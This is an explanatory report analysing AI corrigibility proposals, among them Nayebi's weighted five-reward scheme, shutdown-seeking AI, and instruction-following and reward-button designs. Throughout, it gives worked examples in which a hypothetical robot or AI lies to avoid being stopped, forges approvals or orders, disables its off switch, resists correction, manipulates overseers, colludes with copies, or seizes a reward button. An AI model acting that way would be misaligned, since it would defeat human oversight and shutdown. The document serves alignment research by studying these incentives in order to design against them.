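Forging an approval wouldn't increase the deference reward either, because that reward depends on waiting, not on the reply. It could increase the task payoff by up to 20 points if the person would have refused. The AI would lose 120 points under the truthfulness reward if the forged approval counted as one of its own statements. Theorem 1 doesn't establish whether a forgery counts, because only the person can reply in the game. Designers would have to ensure that anything the AI writes into the order channel counts as a message from the AI.

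True statements leave the AI more room to influence orders. In the last step of the proof, Nayebi has the AI choose the truthful message with the highest expected task reward, given how the person will respond. A hospital robot might correctly say that a route through a ward is 40 metres shorter, without mentioning that the patients are asleep. The latest version of the paper, from February 2026, says that the low-impact reward blocks true but misleading statements that lead to irreversible outcomes. Waking the patients is reversible, so the low-impact reward won't protect them unless someone included noise among its measures.

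The low-impact reward may even make the AI prefer a veto. Nayebi describes its purpose as preventing irreversible actions that the person has not explicitly approved. But the formula compares the world after the person's reply with the world in which the AI did nothing, so it seems to penalise the effects of approved actions too. Suppose the robot's wheels mark the floor, and the floor's condition is one of the things measured. An approved delivery then scores 100 + 60 − 25 + 10 = 145, and a refused one scores 160. The robot does better if the person refuses, so it will mention the marks and leave out that somebody is waiting for the parcel, though both are true. If it can propose to do nothing, it scores 160 whatever the person answers.

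Nayebi doesn't discuss this case. Designers could avoid it by measuring only things that normal work leaves alone, such as the power supply to the switch, though the reward would then guard against fewer kinds of harm. They could also exempt effects that a person has approved, but the protection would then depend on how well that person understood the proposal.

### The person who has to answer

A robot with these weights gives up 200 points whenever it acts without asking, so it asks about everything. An assistance-game AI stops asking once it knows the answer, but this robot earns the same reward for asking whether or not the question is useful.

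A supervisor who can spend an hour a day on the robot's requests has five minutes per request if the robot asks once for each of its 12 daily deliveries, but only five seconds if it asks at every corner, 720 times a day. In the many-round version, the AI can also create other agents that inherit all five rewards, and fifty of them would produce fifty requests a round.

A supervisor with five seconds per request will probably approve most of them unread. Nayebi's proof that an AI can be corrigible without being beneficial includes an example in which the person approves everything. Each approved action is worth −2, while switching the AI off would have been worth −1. The AI waits for approval, tells the truth and leaves the off switch alone, but the person still loses 2 every time. In a January 2026 talk, Nayebi said that corrigibility can fail to be beneficial when overseers are not vigilant.

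The guarantee that the AI benefits people in a single round therefore depends on two conditions: the person must be vigilant, which Carey and Everitt define as refusing whenever the available information favours stopping, and switching the AI off at the start must do no harm on average. Vigilance is plausible for one decision but much less so for the seven-hundredth of the day, and the top-ranked reward encourages the behaviour most likely to weaken it. The task reward gives the AI some reason to care about a tired supervisor's mistakes, but those mistakes can lower its score by at most 20 points, whereas sparing the supervisor a question lowers it by 200.

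Nayebi lets designers choose the list of actions, so they can reduce the burden by defining actions broadly. One approval could then cover a whole delivery, or a whole day of deliveries. But the broader the action, the less the person knows about what they are approving.

How useful the AI remains is a separate matter. Hudson argues that the existing literature does not specify goals that are both corrigible and competitive with the alternatives. Nayebi's theorems show only that the AI does its task as well as an AI can while waiting for permission at every step, not that it is competitive.

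### What the AI loses when somebody stops it

Theorem 3 extends the game to many rounds, in which the AI maximises the discounted sum of its weighted scores. Once the person answers "off", the AI stays off for the remaining rounds.

Rewarding the AI for waiting causes trouble here. A robot that is off isn't waiting for a decision, and Nayebi's definition gives a deference reward of 0 for any move other than the three listed. The robot presumably keeps the truthfulness reward, because it says nothing false. So with the weights above, and ignoring the task reward, an honest robot scores 160 in each round it waits and 60 in each round it is off.

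Suppose the robot has a long job and a discount factor of 0.9, which makes all the later rounds together worth nine times the present one. The robot knows that an honest message will lead the person to stop it now, but that if it is not stopped this round, the person will approve its later proposals. Every task payoff is 0. The following calculation is this report's, not Nayebi's.

| What the robot does | Score this round | Later rounds | Total |
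|---|---|---|---|
| Waits and tells the truth, and the person stops it | 160 | 540 | 700 |
| Waits and lies, and the person approves | 40 | 1,440 | 1,480 |
| Acts unasked, at the highest switch and impact penalties | −170 | 1,440 | 1,270 |

The robot does best by lying, and even acting without asking is better for it than letting the person stop it. It can disable the switch and be penalized only once, because the penalty compares each move with doing nothing in the same round. With these numbers, lying is worthwhile at any discount factor above about 0.55, and acting without asking is worthwhile at any above about 0.77.

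So the many-round AI has a reason to prevent an order to stop, and no reason to cause one. It does have a reason to keep asking for more decisions. Suppose the robot's job ends with the delivery. It scores 170 if it gets approval and delivers at once, but 160 + 0.9 × 170 = 313 if it first spends a round asking permission for something pointless. Theorem 3 doesn't cover this trick, because the theorem fixes the number of rounds in advance.

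Nayebi responded to a related worry in the comments on *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, a summary of the work for a general audience. Nayebi argued that the four safety rewards are local tests of a single step, so the best action doesn't depend on predictions about the future, and only the task reward covers later steps. An AI built that way would have no reason to lie for the sake of later rounds, but the AI in Theorem 3 is different because its five rewards are all added up over time. The commenter accepted that the formal scheme does what its designer wants, but replied that the challenge is getting an actual AI to consider only the current step for the four safety rewards. Hudson's transformation avoids this difficulty by using a discount factor of 0.

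### How impatient the AI has to be

Theorem 3 does contain a safeguard against trading a violation now for rewards later. It requires each of the three margins to be larger than

2 × (α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅) × γ / (1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor. This is the most that the AI's present choice could change the value of all later rounds. If every margin exceeds it, no future gain can justify a violation.

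According to the appendix to the first version, from July 2025, suitable weights exist for discount factors up to 1/3 in the best case, and designers can reach the required margin by raising α₄. But α₁, α₂ and α₃ must all stay above α₄, so raising α₄ forces them up too, which increases the value of the future.

The true ceiling is lower, and it takes only a few lines to derive (again, the derivation is this report's). The low-impact margin is mα₄ − 2Bα₅, which is less than α₄ because m is at most 1. The sum in the brackets is more than 4α₄, because four weights are at least as large as α₄. The condition can therefore hold only if

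α₄ > 8α₄ × γ / (1 − γ),

which means that γ must be below 1/9. The deference margin has to pass the same test, and at the best possible weights that makes α₁ about twice α₄. The sum is then more than 5α₄, and γ must be below 1/11. With the robot's weights of 100, 80, 60, 50 and 1, it must be below 1/121.

The 2026 version keeps the same conditions, so the ceiling also applies to it. An AI that meets them values the next round at less than a tenth of this one, and a delivery worth 10 that is three rounds away at less than 0.01. The same discount factor applies to the task reward, so the AI would be nearly useless for long jobs.

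For higher discount factors, the appendix recommends clipping rewards, or cutting off very high and very low values. Clipping every round to the same range can't help once γ reaches 1/2, because the future can then be worth at least as much as the whole range of scores within one round, and no margin inside a round can be wider than that range. Designers would have to clip later rounds more severely than the present one, which is another way of making the AI ignore the future. The first version also lists, as future work, widening the gaps between the weights as γ approaches 1. That won't help either, since the ceiling of 1/11 holds however wide the gaps are.

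The lying robot shows that a more patient AI would misbehave in some cases, but none of this proves that it always would, because the conditions are only those required for Nayebi's proof.

Impatience also weakens the guarantee about errors. Nayebi says that the chance of a violation grows only in proportion to the errors in the AI's rewards and planning. This is true for a fixed number of rounds, but the formula multiplies the errors by 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² and so on, with one term per round. With γ below 1/11 and ten rounds, the multiplier is more than 2.3 billion. An AI that barely values the tenth round can do almost anything in it and still count as a nearly perfect planner.

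Another part of the theorem concerns a "control meter" that runs from 0 (full human control) to 1 (no human control). Nayebi proves that if the AI commits no violations, the chance of the meter passing a level λ within T rounds is at most e^(−λ²/2T). This bound is always below 1, but for a level of 0.9 and 100 rounds it is 99.6%.

### When the AI is guaranteed to benefit people

The last part of Theorem 3 guarantees that the AI is at least as good for people as one they switch off immediately, if the total error is below a certain limit. According to Nayebi, this limit is meaningful when g ≥ B, where g is the lowest expected task payoff in any round without a violation.

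But B is the cap on the task payoff, so g can never exceed it. The condition holds only if g equals B, which means every safe round yields the highest possible payoff. Even then, the error limit is zero. The guarantee doesn't cover a robot whose good deliveries are worth 8 out of 10, however accurately it has learned its rewards.

The problem comes from a cautious step in the proof, which allows that switching the AI off could be worth as much as B in every round. If being off is worth 0, as it is for the delivery robot, the proof needs only a small change. A robot that commits no violations then has an expected benefit of at least g per round, and vigilance ensures that g isn't negative. If g is above zero, the guarantee also holds with a small chance of violations. This repaired version still depends on a vigilant person and on the limits to the discount factor.

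### Whether five rewards are really one

Nayebi motivates the ranking with an impossibility result. Proposition 1 says that no single reward, added up over time, can meet all five requirements of Soares and colleagues in every environment that contains these three things:

- an "off" action, after which the AI gets 0 for ever
- a "rewire" action, after which it gets more than twice the best ordinary reward for ever
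- catastrophic states that people consider bad but in which the AI's reward is positive

An AI that maximises such a reward resists shutdown because continuing to run is worth more than 0. It rewires itself as soon as it can, and it will accept a catastrophe if a large enough reward follows.

Yet Nayebi's scheme also produces a single number in each round and adds it up over time. Nayebi argues that the impossibility result doesn't apply because, although the AI adds five rewards together, the gaps between their weights make the top four dominate the task reward. The weights do have that effect, but the AI still has a single combined reward. If the scheme escapes the result, it does so because that reward includes points for waiting and penalties for harm. Proposition 1 excludes such a reward by assumption, since it fixes the reward for being off at zero and the reward for a catastrophe above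 zero. It shows that a reward which leaves out obedience and harm will not make an AI corrigible, but not that designers need several rewards instead of one.

The weighted sum is also vulnerable to the rewire action. The delivery robot can score at most 170 in an ordinary round, so rewiring would give it at least 340 in every later round. With a discount factor of 0.9, the robot would total at most 1,700 by behaving well. It would total at least 2,760 by rewiring, even if it incurred every possible penalty in the round when it did so. As before, only a very low discount factor protects the weighted sum.

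In the 2026 talk, Nayebi objected that in earlier designs an unrestricted task reward could outweigh any finite penalty. The five weights would have the same problem if the task reward had no cap, so the cap is as important as the ranking in keeping the task reward from outweighing the others.

A strict ranking would avoid these trade-offs, but the same commenter on *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees* argued that it would in practice make an AI consider only the top reward, because options with uncertain effects will hardly ever tie exactly on that reward. If one corridor gave the robot a one-in-a-million better chance of receiving a stop signal, the robot would have to take it, no matter how late the parcel would be.

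The weighted sum lets the robot ignore a difference that small, but it may also let it ignore bigger ones. None of the three gap conditions includes α₂, the weight on switch access, because the proof assumes that waiting doesn't affect the switch. An approved action might affect it. Suppose a tunnel with poor reception reduces the chance that the off switch works by 10 percentage points. With a weight of 80, this lowers the robot's score by 8, less than the 10 it gains from the delivery. The robot will propose the tunnel, and a person who doesn't know about the reception may well approve.

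The 2026 version partly remedies this by rounding every impact penalty up to the next fixed step. If switch access is also one of the low-impact measures and the step is 0.5, the tunnel lowers the robot's score by another 25 points, and the robot avoids it. But a one-in-a-million change would also lower the score by 25, so rounding up brings back the problem with strict ranking.

### From the proofs to a working system

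Nayebi also asks what people can verify if somebody tampers with the AI. No program can decide, for every possible AI and environment, whether the AI will ever break the rules. Someone could build an AI that breaks the rules exactly when some other program stops, so a program that could decide this could also decide whether any given program eventually stops. That task, called the halting problem, is known to be impossible. But an auditor can run the AI repeatedly for a fixed number of steps and count violations, so Nayebi recommends frequent short audits. The audit in the appendix to the paper's first version passes any AI whose estimated chance of a violation is below one quarter, so it would probably pass an AI that misbehaves in one run out of ten.

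Another objection is that an AI might propose something that corrupts the measurements its rewards depend on, for example through a faulty sensor. Nayebi replies that the switch and low-impact rewards would penalise this, because they compare the result with what would have happened if the AI had done nothing, a baseline set by the environment rather than the AI. In practice, separate monitors that the AI doesn't control could estimate this baseline.

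In the first version, Nayebi called the scheme the first implementable framework for corrigibility and suggested a signal for each reward in existing language models. The signal for deference was the probability that the model assigns to stopping, and the signal for truthfulness was a check of the model's statements against retrieved documents. Nayebi acknowledged that the truthfulness and low-impact signals had been used only on short chats, and that agents working for hours would need richer data. In the 2026 version, Nayebi no longer calls the scheme implementable, writing that the results are not a turn-key solution for current language models and that the next step is to develop ways of learning the rewards. Nayebi reports no experiments, and as of late 2026 nobody seems to have published a test of the five rewards in a trained model.

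## Making deference or shutdown the only goal

The robot in Nayebi's scheme proposes the tunnel because it gets a payoff for the delivery. All the designs so far include a task payoff, which has to be balanced against obedience. Another group of proposals gives the AI no task payoff. The AI's only goal is to shut down, to keep people in control of it, or to follow instructions, and it does useful work only because the work serves that goal.

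An AI that wants only to obey a shutdown order looks like the worst case under the threshold formula. The task is worth nothing to the AI, so v and χ are both zero, and any positive payoff for an order gives the AI a reason to cause one. The harm depends on how many orders the AI wants and how it can get them.

### An AI that wants only to shut down

Soares and colleagues tried to remove an AI's incentive to get itself shut down, but *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) makes shutdown the AI's only final goal and has people put obstacles in its way. In one example, they lock the shutdown button in a safe that the AI could open only by cracking cryptographic codes, and offer it access to the button in exchange for completed tasks. The AI does the tasks unless it learns to hack, in which case it opens the safe and shuts itself down instead of running loose on its owners' network.

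The same method can detect other abilities. Designers could put the shutdown procedure on a website to detect an AI that has learned to go online, or put the shutdown button in the room next to a locked-up robot to detect one that can escape. They could also order the AI not to shut down, so that it can reach its goal only by learning to disobey.

Goldstein and Robinson also argue that this AI has little reason to hoard resources. An AI that wants at least a thousand paperclips can never be quite certain that it has made them, so it may keep making and counting them indefinitely. Once an AI has shut down, it can't keep acting. Before then, it can't wrongly believe that it has shut down, because it must be running to consider the question.

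They also think the goal would be fairly easy to train. Designers could reward the AI whenever it pressed a shutdown button, which seems much simpler than teaching it the exact balance of payoffs that indifference requires. But the AI might learn to care about the button rather than the shutdown, in which case it would disconnect the button and keep pressing it. It might also want as many shutdowns as possible. Or it might regard every copy of itself as part of itself, and try to destroy the world to make sure they had all stopped.

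If training does instil the intended goal, an AI that fabricates a shutdown order does little damage. When it opens the safe and presses its own shutdown button, its owners lose some work but learn that it can now hack. Soliciting an order is part of the design, since the AI works in order to earn its shutdown. It also has no reason to collect thousands of orders, because it wants a single permanent shutdown. The remaining danger is that it will provoke people into shutting it down.

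### Threats and slow shutdowns

Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that their AI might behave as annoyingly or dangerously as it can so that people switch it off. They imagine an AI that is supposed to draw cute animals but produces disturbing images instead. They attribute this to a fault in the obstacles to shutdown, not in the goal of being shut down. Once the AI is off, its designers can build a new version that gains less from misbehaving than from working.

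One way to do this is to shut the AI down slowly. When it misbehaves, people cut its computing power until it is almost off and too weak to manipulate anyone or speed up the shutdown.

Suppose shutdown is worth 100 to the AI and loses 1% of its remaining value for every hour the AI has to wait. Doing a 20-hour job and then being shut down is worth about 82. If drawing disturbing images gets the AI switched off within an hour, drawing them is worth 99, so it does that instead. If the images lead to an extra 100 hours of near-shutdown first, drawing them is worth only about 36, and the AI does the job. But if the job takes 200 hours, doing it is worth about 13, and the AI draws the images. The near-shutdown therefore has to last longer than the remaining work. It also deters only an impatient AI, unless it makes the final shutdown less certain.

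People could deter a patient AI by permanently leaving it almost, but not completely, off if it misbehaves. They would have to keep to this policy even while the AI was threatening serious damage. Goldstein and Robinson suggest an exception in a footnote, where they write that people could let the AI shut down immediately if they noticed it trying to disempower humanity. That might well be the best response to the emergency, but an AI that expected it would have a reason to try to disempower humanity.

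Goldstein and Robinson's best reply is that designers can learn from each failure, since each one ends with the AI switched off. This is plausible if the AI's early attempts to provoke a shutdown are mild. It is much less reassuring if the AI can work out in advance that people may tolerate disturbing images but not an attack on the power grid. The damage doesn't lower the AI's payoff, so its only reason to choose a milder provocation is that a severe one might work less well.

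The AI may also be less useful than its owners would like, because it keeps finding ways to get switched off. Goldstein and Robinson suggest using shutdown-seeking AIs to test the development process, then giving deployed AIs other goals, but the deployed AIs would then lack the tripwire. A shutdown-seeking AI might also resist an attempt to replace its goal, since an AI with a different goal would be less likely to shut down.

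### Deferring without wanting orders

Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose an AI whose overriding objective is to empower particular people, called its principals, to guide, correct and control it. In a February 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Harms explained why this should be the AI's only goal. Earlier researchers gave an AI a separate goal, such as making the world good, and then tried to make it accept shutdown. Harms argues that the separate goal gave the AI a reason to resist, and that removing the goal removes that reason.

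Harms thinks the AI should want people to have the power to make good changes. It shouldn't enjoy being switched off, because then it would either shut down immediately or, in Harms's words, act "really spooky so that the humans shut it down". Nor should it simply want people to change it, because then it might change itself.

An AI can follow orders without having obedience as its goal. In one of Harms's illustrations, an owner tells an AI to draw cats. The AI complies because spoken orders are one of the ways the owner can correct it, and ignoring them would weaken the owner's control. After drawing for some hours, it checks whether it should continue.

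An AI that only carries out orders might never mention that its off switch is broken. It could also obey each order exactly while steering the person who gives it. For example, if it is told to shut down, it might have several reasonable ways to check that it understood, some of which would lead the person to withdraw the order. If it would rather keep running, it has a reason to pick one of those.

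If an AI values obedience in itself, the orders it seeks depend on how it keeps score.

| What the AI wants | Orders that help it |
|---|---|
| To obey as many orders as possible | Frequent, trivial ones |
| To obey a high proportion of its orders | Easy ones that make up for its failures |
| Never to disobey an order | None at all |
| To keep people able to correct it | Those that help people correct it |

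An AI rewarded for the number of orders it obeys gets as much credit for saying hello as for finishing a 1,000-hour research project. If a greeting takes one second, it could obey 3.6 million orders to say hello in the time the project takes, so it has a reason to steer people toward asking for greetings. An AI rewarded for the percentage of orders it obeys, and which has obeyed nine out of ten, can raise its rate from 90% to 99% by getting people to give it 90 easy ones. An AI whose only goal is never to disobey can achieve this by disconnecting its microphone so that it hears no orders.

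The AI that Harms proposes gains nothing from receiving an order, so it has little reason to provoke one. Ramming shelves would waste its principal's money and attention and reduce the principal's control. It also has little reason to fabricate orders, because Harms insists that the principal must be a specific person or group, not an input channel or whoever has the password. An AI whose goal was to obey a console could type the orders itself. But an AI can be wrong about who its principal is. If it believes it serves a wiser, future Alice, it may treat its own guess about what she would say as an order and ignore the real Alice.

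It is harder to rule out an AI that solicits correction. One downside Harms expects is an AI that half-follows its owner around the house while he is trying to relax, because he can correct it only if he pays attention to it. It leaves him alone once he explains that he needs rest to correct it well, but otherwise it keeps making itself noticeable. Harms also thinks that an AI can always use spare time or money to become slightly easier to correct. An assistance-game AI has no reason to ask a question once it has the answer, but this AI could always ask for another review.

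The AI's goal gives it some reason for restraint, since an owner overwhelmed by trivial reports can't correct it well. It might therefore write minor observations in a journal and interrupt the owner only for serious ones. No one knows whether a trained AI would strike this balance. According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, essentially no empirical work has tested the proposal.

The proposal also depends on what the AI takes "empower" to mean. Harms warns that an AI that simply maximised its principal's power might make that person dictator of the galaxy before handing over the off switch. The AI therefore needs to learn a cautious idea of control, which Harms hopes is simple enough for training to get close to.

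### Whether a deferential AI stays deferential

Approximate deference may be enough if a roughly deferential AI helps correct the errors in its own deference. Christiano (2017), in an essay also called *Corrigibility*, imagines an AI that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences, including the preference that it remain correctable. It turns off when the overseer presses the button because the overseer wants it to at that moment, which doesn't require a delicate balance of payoffs.

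An AI with slightly wrong goals would normally build successors with the same goals, so the error would persist. Christiano's AI wants what its overseer wants. If it is slightly wrong about what that is, it still knows that the overseer would prefer it to be more accurate, so it helps correct the error and tries to build successors that share the overseer's actual preferences. Christiano calls this a "broad basin of attraction", because AIs that start with many different small errors should end up in roughly the same acceptable place.

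Christiano doesn't extend this to every AI that defers. If an AI shares people's long-term values and defers only because doing so serves those values, a small difference in values can turn it into an adversary. Christiano thinks the same can happen in an assistance game if the AI infers the wrong values.

To avoid manipulating people, the AI also needs only a rough idea of what they want. Suppose it imagines asking its overseer how happy each proposed action would make them. Christiano argues that if the AI is considering an action because the action would mislead the overseer, it should easily predict the overseer's objection. The same applies to an AI that considers ramming shelves so that someone will order it to stop. The overseer would rate the ramming badly, and the order that follows wouldn't make up for it. The overseer would rate a forged order just as badly, but might not object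 to needless questions, because some overseers like to be consulted.

The best argument that training on deference produces a deferential character, rather than a desire for orders, starts with how orders arise in training. In most exercises they arrive whatever the AI does, so seeking extra ones earns no reward and wastes time. If the AI can influence the orders, the people rating it can penalise it for contriving them. All the rewarded behaviour then involves responding well to requests, which an AI can learn to do without learning to make people ask more often. If it does end up wanting orders slightly, its broader deference leads it to report the flaw and help remove it. On this argument, the extra training reward for obedience never makes the AI itself value obeying more than succeeding, so the theorem about causing orders doesn't apply.

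How much the AI would help remove its appetite for orders depends on how strong that appetite is. Suppose the AI expects to bring about 1,000 extra orders over its lifetime, and values each order it obeys at 1. Obeying an instruction to stop seeking orders gains it 1 and loses it 1,000, so it might resist this correction even if it accepts every other one. Now suppose it also values going along with people's wishes, which makes accepting this correction worth an extra 50. It will then accept if it values each order at less than about 0.05. So Christiano's argument can work for an AI with a weak appetite for orders and fail for one with a strong appetite.

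An AI can correct its own drift only if it understands what deference is, wants to be deferential, and notices when its motives are changing. Nobody has a reliable way to measure those motives. As an AI becomes more capable, it will also probably learn to protect itself from outside interference, which may make it less willing to accept correction. Harms considers this perhaps the best argument against aiming for corrigibility.

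Christiano also says that the claim applies mostly to situations like those in training, and that learned deference is not an adequate safeguard against failures of the learning process itself. He gives only about a 50% chance that a clean, useful concept of corrigibility exists. His argument is a reason to expect small errors to shrink, but experiments are needed to find out whether ordinary training gets an AI close enough for that to happen.

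### Following instructions as the main aim

*Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (Herd, 2024) proposes making instruction-following the central goal of advanced AI. Under this approach, which Herd also calls "do what I mean and check", the AI works out what the person intended and asks if it isn't sure. Designers wouldn't have to specify human values precisely, and the AI could help them keep it aligned as it became more capable. The later *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* describes this as, in effect, the main target developers already have. Herd now thinks they are more likely to pursue it than before, but that it will be harder to get right.

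An AI's existing instructions would rule out much of the bad behaviour it could use to get new ones. *Giving AIs safe motivations* argues that sabotage, escape and attempts to take over the world would flagrantly violate most reasonable instructions. Ramming shelves or forging a message from an operator would too. An instruction-following AI therefore has a reason not to provoke or fabricate orders, as long as it cares more about the instructions it already has than about those it could obtain.

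An AI whose only goal is to obey needs a way to rank conflicting instructions. If the latest instruction always takes priority, a forged message could cancel the rule against forgery. If the earliest does, people can't correct a mistake in it. The AI might also give itself the first instruction, such as to maximise something easy and ignore whatever people say later. Designers can stop it from openly giving itself orders by leaving it off the list of who may give instructions, but it could still influence the people on the list.

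Whether the AI has a reason to influence its users depends on what it learned to want. If it wants to do whatever its user currently wants, changing the user's mind has no obvious benefit, and most users don't want to be manipulated. If it wants a good record of following instructions, it benefits from getting easier instructions. When asked to find a cure for a disease, it might persuade the user to settle for a summary of recent research. The user gives no more orders than before and freely agrees to the change, so a test that counted only extra orders would miss this influence.

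Developers could tell the AI to reveal any attempt to influence them. That works if the AI gives this instruction enough weight, but an AI that expects to gain a great deal by getting people to give it easier instructions may disobey once and lie about its attempt to influence them. Defenders of the approach expect people to have time to question and retrain weaker AIs before this becomes dangerous. That would help, though a weak AI may behave well only because it can't yet influence people enough to gain from it.

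Checking also gives the AI a legitimate reason to ask for instructions, so designers would need to make sure it gets no extra reward for asking. If every confirmation counts as another instruction followed, the AI has an incentive to split one job into fifty and ask about each.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* suggests a way to avoid most of these incentives. It argues that an AI's long-term goals about outcomes are not the motivations that matter most for following instructions safely, and that people mostly shouldn't give AIs such goals. An AI that cares only about handling its present instruction well has no reason to solicit, provoke or fabricate future ones. Hudson's transformation relies on a similar restriction, setting the discount factor to 0. The difficulty is training an AI that can plan a long project without also caring how many instructions it will get next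 month.

### An AI that wants its button pressed

The extreme case is an AI that wants the reward signal itself. In *Reward button alignment* (2025), Byrnes imagines designers connecting an AI's reward function to a button on a wall. After a few presses, the AI wants more presses, as an animal might want more of an addictive drug after a few doses. People can then promise to press the button if the AI does something useful.

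Suppose an AI wants a button pressed. Its operators could give it $100,000 and offer to press the button if it makes $1 billion. They would withdraw the money, spend a year checking for crimes and other "funny business", and press the button only if they were satisfied. Byrnes thinks this could produce a lot of useful work as long as the AI has no easier way to get the button pressed. But he calls it a terrible plan, because a sufficiently capable AI will manipulate people into pressing the button or take control of it.

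Here people press the reward button when they are pleased, so misbehaving is a poor way to get a press directly. The AI could still create a problem so that people will reward it for fixing it, like firefighters who set fires. It can also get presses by persuading people that bad work is good. Byrnes considers asking the AI for a better plan for aligning AI, and having a second copy argue against its proposals. But both copies want control of the reward buttons, so they have a reason to cooperate against the people judging them.

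The greatest danger is that an AI seeking button presses will fabricate them. A shutdown-seeking AI that reaches its button presses it once and stops, but this one would want to keep getting presses, and would have to keep people away from the button. Byrnes expects it would probably want to wipe out most or all of humanity if it could, though it might instead force or brainwash people into pressing.

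Byrnes discusses a refinement from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The AI would value secret numbers, or tokens, that people give it at a steady rate and can destroy if it rebels. The first token would provide 99% of the AI's maximum utility, the next 99% of what remained, and so on. If R is all the utility the AI can still gain, the next token is worth 0.99R and all later ones together are worth 0.01R. If cooperating carries a 1% risk of losing each token, it is worth about 0.99R. If rebelling carries a 2% risk of losing the next token but secures every later one, it is worth 0.98 × 0.99R + 0.01R, or about 0.98R, so the AI cooperates.

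The scheme fails if the AI thinks people may break their promises, since that makes cooperation riskier. It also requires designers to give the AI an exact utility function, which Byrnes says current methods can't do. He thinks other training methods could make the basic idea of secret tokens work, but considers the tokens only slightly better than a button on a wall.

People could also hide the button. After the AI sent an email, they could pause the AI, read and score the email, and deliver the reward as they restarted the AI. The AI would never see anyone press the button, so it might come to like sending good emails for their own sake instead of wanting the button pressed. It would then have no obvious reward signal to solicit or fake, but Byrnes still expects it to want a copy of itself on the internet, where it could gain power.

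## Whether a reward can ignore orders the AI brought about

An obedience premium does harm only if the AI can collect it by causing orders. If a designer could withhold the premium for those orders and give it for all others, the delivery robot could receive 12, or even 1,000, for stopping on command and still have no reason to ram shelves. The designer would need a way to distinguish orders the robot caused from orders that would have come anyway. The robot would also have to remain willing to report a cracked wheel, even though that report leads to an order too.

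### Penalising manipulation

The simplest fix is to keep the extra reward for obeying and deduct points for deceiving or manipulating people. Soares and colleagues rejected penalties of this kind because an AI that benefits from influencing people has an incentive to find "exotic ways" of doing so that don't match the designer's definition of deception. Their example is an AI with an incentive to hide a faulty goal from its programmers, but the argument applies equally to one with an incentive to get people to give it orders.

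Suppose the delivery robot still gets 12 points for obeying, but the designer deducts 5 for forged signals and deliberate damage. The reward for fabricating an order falls from 12.0 to 7.0, and the reward for provoking one falls from 11.5 to 6.5. The robot then does best by asking needless questions, which still earn it 10.5, compared with 10.2 for honest delivery. If the designer penalises needless questions too, the robot might let its load rattle whenever it passes the supervisor's desk, to prompt an order.

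Soares and colleagues object to the search itself, even if it is likely to fail. They compare adding the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They would rather build a system that never has the incentive.

The best reply is that penalties only have to outweigh the gain on average, even if some attempts go uncaught, and the gain is small if the premium is small. Fabricating gains the robot 1.8 points over honest delivery. If auditors catch one attempt in five and deduct 10 points each time, the average loss is 2 points, which is enough to deter fabrication and the other two methods. Designers can also use several checks, which could include Nayebi's truthfulness reward. If four independent checks each miss half of all attempts, only one attempt in sixteen gets past them all. Penalties during training may also produce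 a model that doesn't look for loopholes, rather than just deterring one that does.

Some evidence supports each side. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) studied a training method in which a lie detector selects answers for a more expensive check. A detector trained on just 300 examples caught 80% of lies and wrongly flagged 5% of truthful answers. In one calculation, if the same budget for expensive checks had been spent on random answers, a lie would have earned an average reward of 1.475 and the truth 1. Targeted checks can therefore make honesty more rewarding than lying where random checks don't. But as the title indicates, a model may also learn to evade the detector, as Soares and colleagues would expect.

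Layered penalties seem reasonable when the checks cover most of what the AI can do. They offer less protection against an AI that can search widely, because it will look for an act that all the checks miss, so their failures are no longer independent.

### Paying for the order that would have come anyway

A designer can instead change which order counts. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an AI told to maximise whatever reward is written in an envelope within the hour. The AI can write the reward itself. If people tell it to maximise the reward that somebody *would have written* had they never switched it on, it gains nothing by writing in the envelope, because what it writes is no evidence of what somebody would have written otherwise.

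They call a learning process uninfluenceable if the AI's goal depends only on facts that its actions can't change, and riggable if the AI can push the expected result towards a goal that is easier to achieve. In their main example, a child will adopt whichever career a parent recommends, and banking pays 10 while medicine pays 1. If the parents agree, asking either one reveals their shared opinion. But if the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses the career by choosing whom to ask. The child will even accept a penalty of 1 for asking the mother, because that leaves 9 rather than the 1 from medicine. Yet if either career were fixed as the goal, asking the father would be better, because it avoids the penalty.

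Armstrong and colleagues trained simple agents in a gridworld version of this example. When the mother was certain to say "banker", the ordinary agent still went to ask her before collecting the money, even though it could predict her answer, because only a spoken answer counted toward its reward. It scored 9.5, while an agent whose reward depended on what she would have said went straight to the money and scored 9.9. When both parents would have said "doctor", the ordinary agent avoided asking and took the money anyway, scoring −0.1 by the correct standard, while the other agent scored 0.9.

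The delivery robot's reward could work the same way. Suppose it depends on the order that would have come if the robot had stayed in its dock. One time in ten, that order would have been to stop, perhaps for a fire drill, and the robot gets 12 for stopping. Otherwise it gets its usual reward for delivering and nothing for stopping.

| What the robot does | Payoff if every order counts | Payoff if only orders that would have come anyway count |
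|---|---|---|
| Just delivers | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| Solicits orders | 10.5 | 9.75 |
| Provokes orders | 11.5 | 7.5 |
| Fabricates orders | 12.0 | 10.11 |

Honest delivery now comes first, however large the reward for stopping. But the last column assumes that the robot ignores any order it caused and finishes the delivery, which is a serious flaw. Suppose the robot heads for a wet floor and the operator shouts "stop". The operator wouldn't have shouted if the robot had stayed in its dock, so stopping earns nothing and delivering earns 10. The robot therefore disobeys orders given in response to its own behaviour, which are most of the orders worth giving.

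The designer could punish disobedience to any real order but reward obedience only to orders that would have come without the robot's influence. The robot would then have no incentive to report the cracked wheel. If the wheel has a 30% chance of ruining the delivery, the robot can expect a reward of 7 for keeping quiet, while reporting the crack gets it stopped and earns nothing. If the designer gives it 7 for stopping, it gains nothing by reporting and still won't bother. If the designer gives it 8, it will report the crack, but it will also try to get itself stopped whenever a delivery looks hard enough that the expected reward is less than 8.

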